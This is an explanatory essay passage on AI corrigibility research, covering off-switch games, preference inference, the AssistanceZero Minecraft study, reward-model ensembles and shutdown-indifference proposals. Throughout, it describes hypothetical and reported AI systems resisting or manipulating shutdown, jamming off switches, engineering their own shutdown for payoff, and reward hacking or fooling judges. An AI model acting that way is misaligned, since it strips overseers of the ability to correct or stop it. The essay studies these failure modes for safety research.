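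An off switch doesn't help if Rob decides whether to obey it. Being switched off is worth 0. The faulty Rob is uncertain about the allergy, but it calculates that the sauce is worth at least 2 either way. Its possible loss (L in the earlier notation) is therefore zero, so it has no incentive to defer.

If the designers instead build Rob to switch off on command, Alice can ask for the plain meal and then tell Rob to switch off if it starts on the other one. A working Rob earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, an average of 0.9. But Carey shows that this protection can fail too. If the faulty Rob can order the food in a way that gives Alice no chance to stop it, it will.

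The theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and of Milli and colleagues do not cover such a system, because they assume that its beliefs about θ and its reward function are correct. Milli and colleagues proposed a test in which a robot obeys its first few orders and checks whether its model explains them, but this test does not catch every error. Carey imagines a system that treats two different actions as one. If Rob treats both "switch off" and "go quiet but carry on working" as "stop", it will perfectly predict Alice's order to stop and so pass the test. Whenever it later decides to stop, it may go quiet and carry on working instead of switching off.

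Carey concludes that an off switch should depend on one small piece of code that engineers can verify, not on the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all being free of serious mistakes. A contributor to *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* replied that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly, and that, as far as he knew, the inventors of the assistance game never claimed it would work despite such errors. Both points are fair, but people use an off switch mainly when something else has gone wrong, so a switch that works only in a system without serious errors is of little use.

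The same contributor connected Carey's criticism with Yudkowsky's. A system that has learned your preferences perfectly can perhaps do without deference. But one that is wrongly convinced you love vanilla ice cream will not change its mind when you ask for chocolate, because it may think you are biased against admitting to such plain tastes. Suppose it is 99.9% sure you love vanilla, and thinks this bias leads vanilla lovers to ask for chocolate 30% of the time, while chocolate lovers ask for it 95% of the time. After your request, it is still about 99.7% sure. Repeating the request won't help if the system attributes every repetition to the same bias.

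Another commenter argued that a system can still learn what irrational people want if it knows exactly how they are irrational. Problems arise when the system has a wrong account of how people's values lead to their actions, or when its prior excludes those values. Even a large amount of data may not correct a wrong account of human error.

### Behaviour that fits every objective

Suppose a machine knew Alice's policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. To learn what she wants, it would have to divide this policy into a reward function, which represents her wants, and a planner, which represents how she acts on them, including her biases. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that the policy does not determine this division.

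Every rainy evening, for example, Alice puts on her running shoes, looks out of the window and sits down on the sofa. All the explanations in this table predict exactly this behaviour.

| What Alice wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To go running | Sensibly, except that bad weather weakens her will |
| To do exactly what she does at every moment | Perfectly |
| Nothing | She would do the same things whatever she wanted |
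| To avoid everything she does | She always picks the worst option |
| To avoid running | She acts as a weak-willed person would who wanted to run |

Most people would choose the first explanation. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function, so observation alone can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result, which shows that whatever a machine in this position does, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy would. If the most it could lose for Alice is 100, no policy guarantees that it will lose less than 50.

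Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation of Alice's behaviour generates her whole policy, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The second, third and fourth explanations in the table come very close to that minimum, because each consists of the policy plus a line or two of code.

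The first explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to state how strongly each of Alice's biases affects her in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of human preferences would need many such details. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability. An explanation 100 bits longer than a rival therefore starts with odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 against it, and no evidence can improve them, because both explanations fit the evidence perfectly.

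The last explanation only adds a minus sign to the reward function and another to the planner, so it is about as simple as the first. If a machine gave equal weight to a reward function R and its opposite, it would value every action at 0.5R − 0.5R = 0. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it would value actions at 0.2R and act as though it were certain of R. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it would value them at −0.2R and try to give Alice the opposite of what she wants. A small difference in the machine's prior therefore decides whether it helps or harms her, even though it never becomes certain which reward function is right.

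Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate explanations are simple, given a reasonable programming language. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex. In support, they point out that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, and that people may revise their own when someone argues with them. A short, acceptable theory of human irrationality would refute the conjecture, but nobody has found one despite long efforts by philosophers and economists.

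People often agree when they infer one another's wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions were not learned from observation alone. A machine would need such assumptions too. The two researchers don't think the problem is hopeless, because a few of these assumptions might be enough for the machine to learn the rest from data. But designers would have to supply those few, and the machine's final objective would depend on which ones they chose.

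Christiano reached a similar conclusion using what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The solver is given unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considered this problem "wide open", even though it removes every practical obstacle to learning about people.

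Making a model's predictions more accurate, which is the usual way to improve it, leads only to imitation here. A machine that followed a perfectly accurate model of Alice would sit down on the sofa, as she does. To do better than she does, it needs to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and accuracy does not separate her mistakes from her wishes. Christiano therefore says that the model of human error "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". He doubts that such a model would be any easier to write than a complete description of human behaviour.

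In narrow tasks, a crude model of error is good enough. Astral Codex Ten mentions engineers who recorded a skilled pilot flying a model helicopter through aerobatic manoeuvres, inferred what the pilot was trying to do, and had a computer fly the helicopter with the same aim. Everyone roughly agrees on what good flying is. Christiano expects the method to work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company, where people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

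### Whether people could correct the final error

Astral Codex Ten published an explanation of Yudkowsky's argument in October 2022, with comments from Russell and replies from Yudkowsky. Russell thought the argument rested on a misunderstanding of his proposal. A system with a sound prior assigns probability to a very wide range of objectives and gradually narrows that range. As long as it can still learn, it acts cautiously, asks permission and observes more. It could become certain that people want coloured paperclips only if its designers had given every other objective a probability of zero. In that case, he wrote, the example only repeats the familiar point that a machine with a fixed objective has an incentive to avoid being switched off.

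Yudkowsky answered that the system stops investigating once it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort, even if it is still uncertain. Suppose that Rob is 95% sure which of two objectives is right, and that acting on the wrong one would lose 1 unit of value. Complete information is worth at most 0.05 units to Rob, so if getting it would use up 0.1 units, Rob stops asking and acts. Rob can also foresee this, so it has a reason to protect itself beforehand.

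Russell also applied the off-switch theorem to the option of staying on to learn, where the action being considered is to do nothing and keep observing. The theorem implies that the system will ask people about this unless it is already certain that they would allow it. Russell saw no problem with the action if it is guaranteed to be harmless. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* offers some support, since the systems in its examples that ignored a shutdown order typically waited or became more careful, and were unlikely to carry out the plan that people had rejected.

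This is reassuring about the period of observation, but Yudkowsky worries about what comes after it. Russell could reply that the system will ask again before it does anything drastic. A system with a sound prior and a correct account of human error would do so. The system that was sure about vanilla would also hear the answer, but would conclude that the person was mistaken.

They also disagreed about how good the learned objective has to be. Russell supposed that the prior excludes the true objective but includes another that would give people at least 99.9% of the value they could have had. A system that maximised this slightly wrong objective would probably still serve people far better than their unaided efforts. In the office robot example, anything above 0.7 would be an improvement.

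That is true if the 0.1% measures lost value. But an objective can also be 0.1% wrong as a description, for instance if it leaves out one of a thousand things that people care about. Neglecting that one variable may lose much more than 0.1% of the value, a danger Russell himself had pointed out in 2014. For example, a prior that omitted only the oxygen in the air would be almost entirely correct. Russell's reply therefore depends on knowing that a small error in the prior will remain a small error in the result, and nobody in the exchange offered a way to know this.

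Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic. He holds that under any rule anyone now knows how to state, a system that had gathered all the evidence worth gathering would settle on an average objective so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. He gave no proof of this. Carey's example and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems show that learning can end badly, but not that it will do so under every rule people might write.

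Russell defended the idea of learning objectives by comparing it to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Writing an algorithm that calculates the root is real progress, even though the algorithm has to be correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he objected that a perfect rule would make correction unnecessary without making the machine accept it, so if the programmers left out a line of the rule, the machine wouldn't let them add it later.

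Some defenders of objective uncertainty reply that fully updated deference is not a separate problem. If the true objective is among the candidates and the system reasons well, it will refuse to switch off only when shutdown would in fact be worse for people. Any harm must therefore come from another source, perhaps a prior that excludes the true objective, or competition that rewards developers more for effective systems than for systems with the right degree of uncertainty. On this view, designers should work on those two problems. A prior that excludes nothing is easy to describe, since it could include every possible computer program, but reasoning with it may be hopelessly difficult.

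This reply correctly identifies the source of the error. But even with a prior over all programs, designers need a rule for how Alice's evening on the sofa counts as evidence for or against each program, so they still have to model her mistakes. Many researchers also wanted machines to accept correction because they expect any prior they write to be wrong somewhere, and the reply doesn't address this. If a machine accepts correction only when its prior is right, its designers still have to solve the original problem of specifying what people want.

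According to Astral Codex Ten, Russell's argument works unless a system could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct, in which case Yudkowsky's works. The theorems support Yudkowsky's view that this is possible. How likely it is depends on how bad the best available prior is and how soon systems will learn so much that they stop asking. Not every error would lead to catastrophe, because a system would need a very strange prior to miss something as obvious as the fact that people do not want to be killed.

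Designers might be able to replace each prior with a better one before its faults become dangerous, if systems keep asking for human guidance for a long time and cognitive science improves as fast as AI until they stop. But each replacement depends on the existing system allowing it, and a capable system that expects good outcomes from acting on its current prior has a reason to prevent the change.

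## Training uncertainty into real systems

Rob and the office robot are uncertain because their designers gave them a prior over possible objectives. A neural network has no such built-in prior. Training adjusts its millions or billions of numbers until its outputs score well. The theorems about deference therefore apply to a trained network only if training has led it to weigh possible objectives against each other, as Rob does.

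Engineers could try to make a network uncertain about its objective by giving it a different hidden goal in every training episode, so that it has to infer the goal from what a person does. They could also reward it for asking questions when a request is ambiguous, or train it with a reward model that estimates the uncertainty of each score. Any of these methods might make the network behave more cautiously, but it is harder to establish whether the network is then uncertain about its objective.

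Suppose engineers train a booking assistant on 1,000 hotel requests. Half the customers want quiet and half want a central location, but none say which, and the assistant scores best if it asks. The network might learn to ask because it represents both possibilities and can use the answer, or it might learn only to ask a question when a hotel request doesn't include a location. The engineers can't use these requests to tell which it has learned. But if a customer later tells the assistant to clear out her inbox, a network that represents her possible wishes has a reason to ask which messages she means, while one that has learned only a rule about hotels may delete everything.

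### Building a house without the blueprint

The best evidence on hidden goals comes from *AssistanceZero*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell and colleagues at Berkeley. Their assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the player's blueprint. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, but this one has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The player and assistant share a score, which rises by one each time either of them correctly places or removes a block and falls by one for each mistake.

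The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that makes a network more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. PPO easily learned to build when it had the blueprint. Without it, most blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. It did slightly better when the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, but they warned that this could be dangerous, because an assistant that gains nothing from the player's work may have an incentive to stop her from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

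The method that worked, also called AssistanceZero, uses a network with one output that estimates the probability of each type of block at each position and another that predicts what the player will do next. A search program adapted from AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, uses these predictions to simulate possible moves and choose among them. If the network gives a probability of 0.4 that a certain position should hold stone, placing stone there is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the assistant does better not to place it. If the player then lays stone on either side and the probability rises to 0.8, placing stone is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

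This is objective uncertainty in the sense the theorems require, because the assistant assigns probabilities to possible goals, revises them when the player acts, and uses them to choose its actions. The main difference is that the network learned from experience how to revise its estimates, instead of having Bayes' rule programmed into it.

The researchers tested the assistants on 1,000 episodes with houses that had not appeared in training. A network that imitated human players took the player's role.

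| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Blocks the player placed or broke | Share the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

They also trained two assistants by methods that resemble current commercial practice. One predicted the player's next action, as autocomplete does for programmers, and the other received further training to copy an expert human helper. A more realistic simulated player needed 245 actions when working alone, 240 and 241 with these assistants, and 179 with AssistanceZero. They did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, because raters could hardly judge whether a single step to the left was better than a step up. The experiment therefore does not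 show that assistance games produce better assistants than reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method they are meant to replace.

Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then once each alone, with the assistant trained to copy an expert, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert. The order varied, and nobody told the participants anything about their helpers. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the copying assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The sample was small, but the results agree with the simulations.

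Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. If the assistant had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. This was the closest the experiment came to deference, because the assistant treated the player's interference as evidence about the goal. But the game had no off switch. The assistant could only move, place or break blocks, or do nothing, so the study could not show whether it would have let anyone stop it.

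The assistant also had help that would be missing outside a game. It learned to predict blueprints because training supplied the correct one for every practice house, and nobody has a blueprint of what people value. It needed an accurate model of the player too, for which the researchers recorded five people over 18 episodes. They tried simulated players that maximised the score, but these finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with them did worst when they worked with other players. Even in this game, a realistic model of how people fall short of perfect play made a difference, as Christiano's remarks about modelling human error would suggest.

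The last row of the table shows that the assistant does just as well without the search program, even though it no longer calculates an action's value from the explicit probabilities. Instead, it follows the output that picks actions, which was trained to copy the search program's choices. That output shares a network with the one that predicts blueprints, so it may rely on the same estimates, or it may have learned rules of thumb that work for houses. AssistanceZero is explicitly uncertain about which house the player wants when it uses search, but without search, the evidence shows only that it behaves as if it were uncertain when it helps with houses like those in its training.

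### Reward models that report their own doubt

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two answers score 2 and 1, the probability that a rater will prefer the first is about 73%. That probability does not measure how reliable the scores are, since it could be the same whether the model had learned from thousands of similar answers or from none.

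The most common way to measure that reliability is to train several reward models on the same data from different random starting points. Where their scores differ, at least some must be wrong. Engineers use these ensembles mainly to limit reward hacking, in which a language model learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

Suppose all five members of an ensemble give an ordinary answer a score of 2. One member gives an odd answer a score of 8, and the other four give it a 1. Which answer scores higher overall depends on how engineers combine the scores.

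| Rule | Ordinary answer | Odd answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 2.4 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 1 |
| Average minus half the variance | 2 | −1.52 |

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested these rules in a simulation where a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. The researchers trained ensembles of five smaller models on its preferences. A language model then wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the ensemble picked the best. With either of the cautious rules, the gold score never fell as the number of answers grew. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training data. When they used reinforcement learning instead, the cautious rules reduced reward hacking but eliminated it only when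 the researchers also added a small penalty for diverging from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the answers worse.

Results were less encouraging with preferences from real people. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared ensembles of reward models that all started from one pretrained network with ensembles of reward models that were each pretrained separately. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared selected summaries with unselected ones. The selected summaries won 85.3% of the time when a single reward model was used to choose them, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared a pretrained network, and 90% with a separately pretrained ensemble.

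But some kinds of reward hacking survived in every ensemble. About 8% of the answers in the training data for a helpful assistant were lists, but after reinforcement learning, about half of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues found that every member of the ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so no disagreement warned of the problem. They explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty fairly well for answers close to the training data but underestimate it further away, where reinforcement learning pushes the language model. The office robot whose prior omitted rubber bands had the same problem.

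Later work has improved how uncertainty is measured without removing this weakness. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for poor answers that the reward model scores highly and adds them to its training data. This made reinforcement learning more stable but took about three times the usual computation. The search relies on an ensemble, however, so it can miss an answer that every member overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting a separate estimate of uncertainty from a single model's score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6% less reward hacking after also accounting for disagreement among raters. Its tests used simple decision problems and simulated robots, so the result may not carry over to language models.

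*RewardUQ* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty. The researchers put an interval around the score of each response and counted a preference between two responses as confident if their intervals did not overlap. For example, if the scores are 2 and 1, a margin of 0.3 on each gives a confident preference, but with a margin of 0.6 the intervals overlap. A good model should be confident when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong. No method was consistently best. Making the networks larger helped less and less, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in the larger ones. They deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so their results do not show which method would best prevent reward hacking.

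Several judges can make the same mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of models judged another model's solutions to school mathematics problems. The solutions improved at first, but with longer training the share of correct solutions fell while the judges' scores kept rising, just as with a single judge. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also concludes that models with different random seeds, or even different models, may share the errors that optimisation finds.

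A reward model that measured its own doubt perfectly would still not make the language model uncertain about its objective. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula covers the usual cautious rules:

effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

E is the average over the rewards that the model considers possible, and β sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the plain average, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. Subtracting part of the variance from the average approximates the values in between. With a β of 10, the odd answer is worth about 2.06, slightly more than the ordinary one. With a β of 1, it is worth about 1.22, which is less than the ordinary one.

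Whatever the value of β, training gives the language model a single number for each answer, just as it would if the reward model had no uncertainty. The language model may learn to avoid unusual answers, but that number gives it no reason to consult anyone. It is like the office robot that had no reason to ask because it was certain every paperclip and staple was worth 0.5.

Engineers could instead keep the ensemble running during use and refer a decision to a person whenever its members disagree. The system as a whole would then respond to explicit uncertainty, but it would still miss any error that all the members shared. The uncertainty would also be in a component separate from the language model, which might have its own objective that led it to try to avoid such checks.

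The way engineers collect preferences can also reduce deference. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a rater who must choose between two answers she cannot compare. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow without making a mistake. A system that assumes she can always rank her options will treat her as error-prone and have less reason to defer to her. Letting raters answer "I can't say" would avoid this, if the system can represent that answer.

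### Training a language model to ask

Raters who train language models usually compare single replies. According to *AssistanceZero*, this discourages models from asking questions. Suppose Alice asks for a hotel room without saying whether she wants a quiet or a central one. The right room scores 10 and the wrong one 0, so guessing scores 5 on average. A reply that only asks a question might score 3, because she still has no room. Training on single replies therefore teaches the model to guess. If raters instead score the whole conversation and subtract 1 for Alice's effort in answering, asking scores 10 − 1 = 9 and the model learns to ask.

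Giving a bonus for questions is less reliable than scoring conversations. If every question earns 3 extra points, the model gets 12 points for asking Alice about the location and 10 for just booking the room, even when she has already said she wants quiet. Trainers could restrict the bonus to requests they have marked as ambiguous, but the model would then learn to recognise what they consider ambiguous, which might not match its own chance of being wrong.

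Laidlaw and colleagues outline how an assistance game could teach a language model to ask questions without a bonus for asking them. Trainers would collect many task descriptions and give each one to a second language model, which would play the user. The assistant would have to find out the task through conversation, and a third model would then judge whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. An assistant that learned to ask useful questions would complete more tasks. It would also gain less by deceiving the user, because the judge would have the task description and could give it a lower score.

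Nobody in the project has yet carried out this proposal, which depends on a judge that the assistant cannot fool. In the mathematics experiment, the model eventually fooled a whole group of judges. The simulated users also need to be realistic, because an assistant that practised with unnaturally clear and patient users might ask real people too many questions or misread their answers.

Knowing when to ask is also difficult. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 experiment in which Gleave and Irving used disagreement within an ensemble to choose which comparisons to show raters, and this worked no better than choosing at random. They were collecting training data rather than asking users questions, but an assistant that asks only when its ensemble disagrees could have the same problem.

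A model that asks excellent questions may still be certain of its objective. A car salesman asks customers what they like because their answers help him sell cars, and he has no doubt that he wants the commission. Similarly, a language model might ask Alice about the hotel because her answer helps it get a high score. It would then change the booking when she says "quiet", but it might not stop when she tells it to stop. In an assistance game, by contrast, the machine's whole objective is what the person wants. If a model has been trained to ask questions, we can conclude at most that it has learned to use people's answers, possibly for some other end.

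### Fixed goals and programmable parts

Astral Codex Ten presents the general form of this objection. Deep learning starts with a network that behaves almost at random, then strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Nobody knows how to insert a particular concept through this process, so there is no obvious way to insert uncertainty about objectives. Yudkowsky gives the example of an instruction to maximise staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise. A system with this objective would be uncertain only until it looked at some snow, and would then make paperclips. Engineers do not know how to give a network even this simple kind of uncertainty.

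A network trained to ask might therefore acquire a fixed goal alongside a habit of asking. Suppose its goal is to complete as many bookings as possible, and customers cancel rooms they dislike. Asking reduces cancellations, so the network asks, and its trainers see the behaviour they wanted. If it later finds a way to make bookings that customers can't cancel, it no longer has a reason to ask. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found in people's behaviour affects machines too. Engineers can at least test a machine in artificial situations, but they can't test every situation it will meet. Training might also give the network no stable goal, in which case neither the objection nor the theorems describe it well.

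According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, Russell replied that this is a limitation of deep learning rather than of AI. Future systems may combine deep learning with more programmable methods, either because this works better or because developers choose it for the sake of alignment. He observed that AlphaZero and similar programs "ARE old-fashioned search-tree players". Yudkowsky granted that engineers can train such systems to pursue simple goals in artificial environments, as long as the training is as varied as the situations the systems face later. But he doubted that this would still hold for a general intelligence that could build other AI systems. He added that engineers can reward a system for making a webcam image look a certain way, but do not know how to direct it at the actual paperclips in front of the camera.

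The Minecraft study came three years after this 2022 exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, and it supports part of what each of them said. AssistanceZero is the kind of system Russell had in mind. It combines a trained network with a programmed search, and its designers found a place for uncertainty about the objective in the output that predicts the blueprint. However, the program has complete information about the Minecraft world, and every goal it can consider is an arrangement of blocks, so it avoids Yudkowsky's problem of directing a system at things in the outside world.

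The assistant's success without search is also awkward for Russell's reply. If a network can learn to copy the programmed part, developers can save computing power by leaving that part out. They would need another reason to keep explicit uncertainty, perhaps that they can inspect it or expect it to work better in unfamiliar situations. The Minecraft study did not test either advantage.

### What incidents with current models can show

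Benavoli and colleagues cite tests in which some language models subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These incidents are relevant to whether capable systems will accept human control, but they do not test Russell's proposal unless the developers built the models to be uncertain about their objectives, which ordinary training from human feedback does not do. Likewise, a language model that shuts down when asked is not evidence for the proposal, since its developers may have trained it to obey without making it uncertain about its objective.

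A fairer test would add an off switch to the Minecraft game. In some episodes the player would press it when the assistant was about to spoil the house, and in others a random device would press it. The assistant would have enough information to tell the two apart and would be able to block the switch. The off-switch theorem predicts that an assistant that calculates with explicit probabilities for the goal will accept the player's decision but block the device whenever it expects to do good by carrying on. An assistant that simply obeys out of habit would accept both. Researchers could then repeat the test with bridges or gardens instead of houses, to see whether the assistant still defers to the player when its training never included that kind of goal.

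## Deference and caution without uncertainty about objectives

A machine can have reasons to accept shutdown other than doubt about what people want. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes a machine that lacks such reasons. It has complete preferences, regards its objective as settled, and expects nothing useful from human oversight. Such a machine has an incentive to weaken people's power to override it, even if its objective is benevolent. Suppose it serves the welfare of a million people, ten of whom control its off switch. If it measures total welfare by adding up each person's, ruining those ten people's lives lowers the total by 0.001%, so the machine gains if escaping their control raises the total by more than that.

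A machine that is uncertain about its objective doesn't fit this description, but neither does one with incomplete preferences, or one that is sure of its goal but values people who catch its mistakes in pursuing it. Designers could also change what the machine gets when someone switches it off.

### Paying the robot the same either way

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it misbehaved. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to being destroyed, so that it would have no reason to do this.

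Soares and colleagues applied the idea to the shutdown button. A fixed score for shutdown did not work, so the agent instead gets a payment that depends on its action *a*:

payment(a) = E[task value | a, button not pressed] − E[shutdown value | a, button pressed]

The coffee robot expects a value of 6 from delivering the coffee, and there is a 0.2 probability that the colleague will switch it off. If shutdown itself is worth 0, the robot receives a compensating reward of 6 when switched off, so carrying on is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 6. Jamming the switch wastes time and is worth only 5.5, so the robot leaves it alone. Frightening the colleague into pressing the switch would also waste time, which lowers both the value of the task and the reward. If the robot spills half the coffee, the reward falls to match the value of what is left. The robot doesn't need to be uncertain about its objective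 or learn anything from the colleague, so this method avoids the problem of fully updated deference.

But the compensating reward has to be exact. If a small error makes it 5.9, carrying on is worth 5.98, and a robot that can jam the switch by losing 0.01 will do so. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls this kind of balance a "knife edge" and says designers will rarely achieve it.

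A robot that is perfectly indifferent to being switched off has no reason to keep its off switch working. It won't reattach a loose wire in the switch if the coffee would cool in the meantime, and it will leave the off switch out of a helper robot if that makes the helper faster to build. Soares and colleagues wanted agents to repair safety measures and to build only helpers that also obey shutdown commands, but they found no proposal that met all their requirements.

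The payment can give the robot a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose the lift is equally likely to be working, which makes delivery worth 6, or broken, which makes it worth 0. If the colleague's decision to press the button is unrelated to the lift, the robot's expected payoff is 3. Now suppose the robot can arrange for her to press the button exactly when the lift is broken. Delivery is then worth 6 whenever she doesn't press the button, so the payment for being switched off is also 6. The robot's expected payoff rises from 3 to 6, although no more coffee gets delivered.

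### No preference between longer and shorter runs

Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference about when they are shut down. Under his condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is roughly the agent's life until shutdown, and lacking a preference between two trajectories means choosing between them at random.

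For example, the robot prefers ten minutes that end with hot coffee to ten minutes that end with lukewarm coffee, but it chooses at random between either of these and being switched off after two minutes. This differs from indifference because improving one of the runs doesn't make the robot prefer it. Similarly, a little extra income may not settle someone's choice between a poor democracy and a richer country without political freedom. A large enough improvement would give a person a preference, but no improvement gives a POST-agent one.

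Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different run lengths. It acts as though it were certain that it could not affect when it is shut down. Suppose a robot earns 1 in its first hour if it leaves its shutdown button alone and 0 if it spends that hour blocking it. Either way, it earns 2 in a second hour if it is still running. People will switch the robot off after one hour with probability 0.9 if it leaves the button alone and 0.1 if it blocks the button.

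| | Total if it runs for one hour | Total if it runs for two hours | Ordinary expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser blocks the button, but a POST-agent does not, because it compares the options separately for each run length and blocking is worse at both lengths. This holds even if its only goal is to make paperclips, so the designers don't have to get the objective right. Thornley hopes that such a simple condition will also be easier to train than good values. His method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, and prevents it from seeing which lengths it chose before.

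*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post, objects that an agent can satisfy incomplete preferences and still manipulate the shutdown button. Suppose a robot is switched off in 40% of cases, delivers lukewarm coffee in another 40%, and delivers hot coffee in 20%. It could cause a shutdown in half of the lukewarm cases, and prevent shutdown in half of the shutdown cases and deliver hot coffee instead. Shutdown would still happen 40% of the time, but hot coffee would rise to 40% and lukewarm coffee would fall to 20%. The robot would prefer this, but people would no longer decide when it stops.

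Thornley replied under the post that resisting shutdown uses up time and energy, so it leaves the agent worse off at every run length, as in the table. An agent that has learned to avoid such options will not choose it. This seems right as long as resisting uses up time or energy that the agent doesn't get back. But another commenter imagined an AI that makes money for its owner by persuading the government to pay a stipend to everyone who runs a money-making AI. The stipend also gives the owner a reason not to switch the AI off, and Thornley's condition would not prevent this plan, because it brings in more money, perhaps at every run length.

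Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this approach reduces performance. He discusses experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where moving onto a button prolongs the game. The agents learned to choose almost evenly between short and long games and to play well in whichever they chose. If a short game yields one coin and a long one yields 100, such an agent averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100. Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to that of someone who doesn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would rather have kept the money. Both ignore their own influence on which outcome occurs. A safety engineer, though, wants the agent to ignore that influence, and whether this is worth the lost performance depends on how likely ordinary agents are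 to resist shutdown.

### Acting on the worst plausible case

An uncertain agent can also be cautious by planning for the worst case rather than averaging over the possibilities. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2020) describe an agent that considers only its most probable hypotheses about the world, taking just enough of them to cover a chosen share of the total probability. It judges each plan by the worst result that any of these hypotheses predicts.

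Suppose the coffee robot can use the usual corridor or take a shortcut across a floor that builders have just laid.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Corridor | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor is sound | 0.90 | 7 | 10 |
| The floor is sticky | 0.09 | 7 | 4 |
| The floor hides an open shaft | 0.01 | 7 | −100 |
| Average | | 7 | 8.36 |
| Worst case, covering at least 95% | | 7 | 4 |

A robot that averages takes the shortcut. The pessimistic robot takes the corridor, although at 95% it hasn't yet considered the shaft. It can also hand the decision to a mentor, and does so roughly when it expects her to do better than its own best worst case. If the robot's best worst case is 7 and someone who knows the building usually manages 8, the robot asks her.

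Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent of this kind will, with high probability, never cause an unprecedented type of event. If nobody has ever been locked out of the room with the off switch, for example, the agent would avoid locking anyone out, even if its designers never thought to forbid it. In the long run, the agent also does at least as well as its mentor, while consulting her less and less. The proof assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, and the agent is an idealisation that no computer could run exactly.

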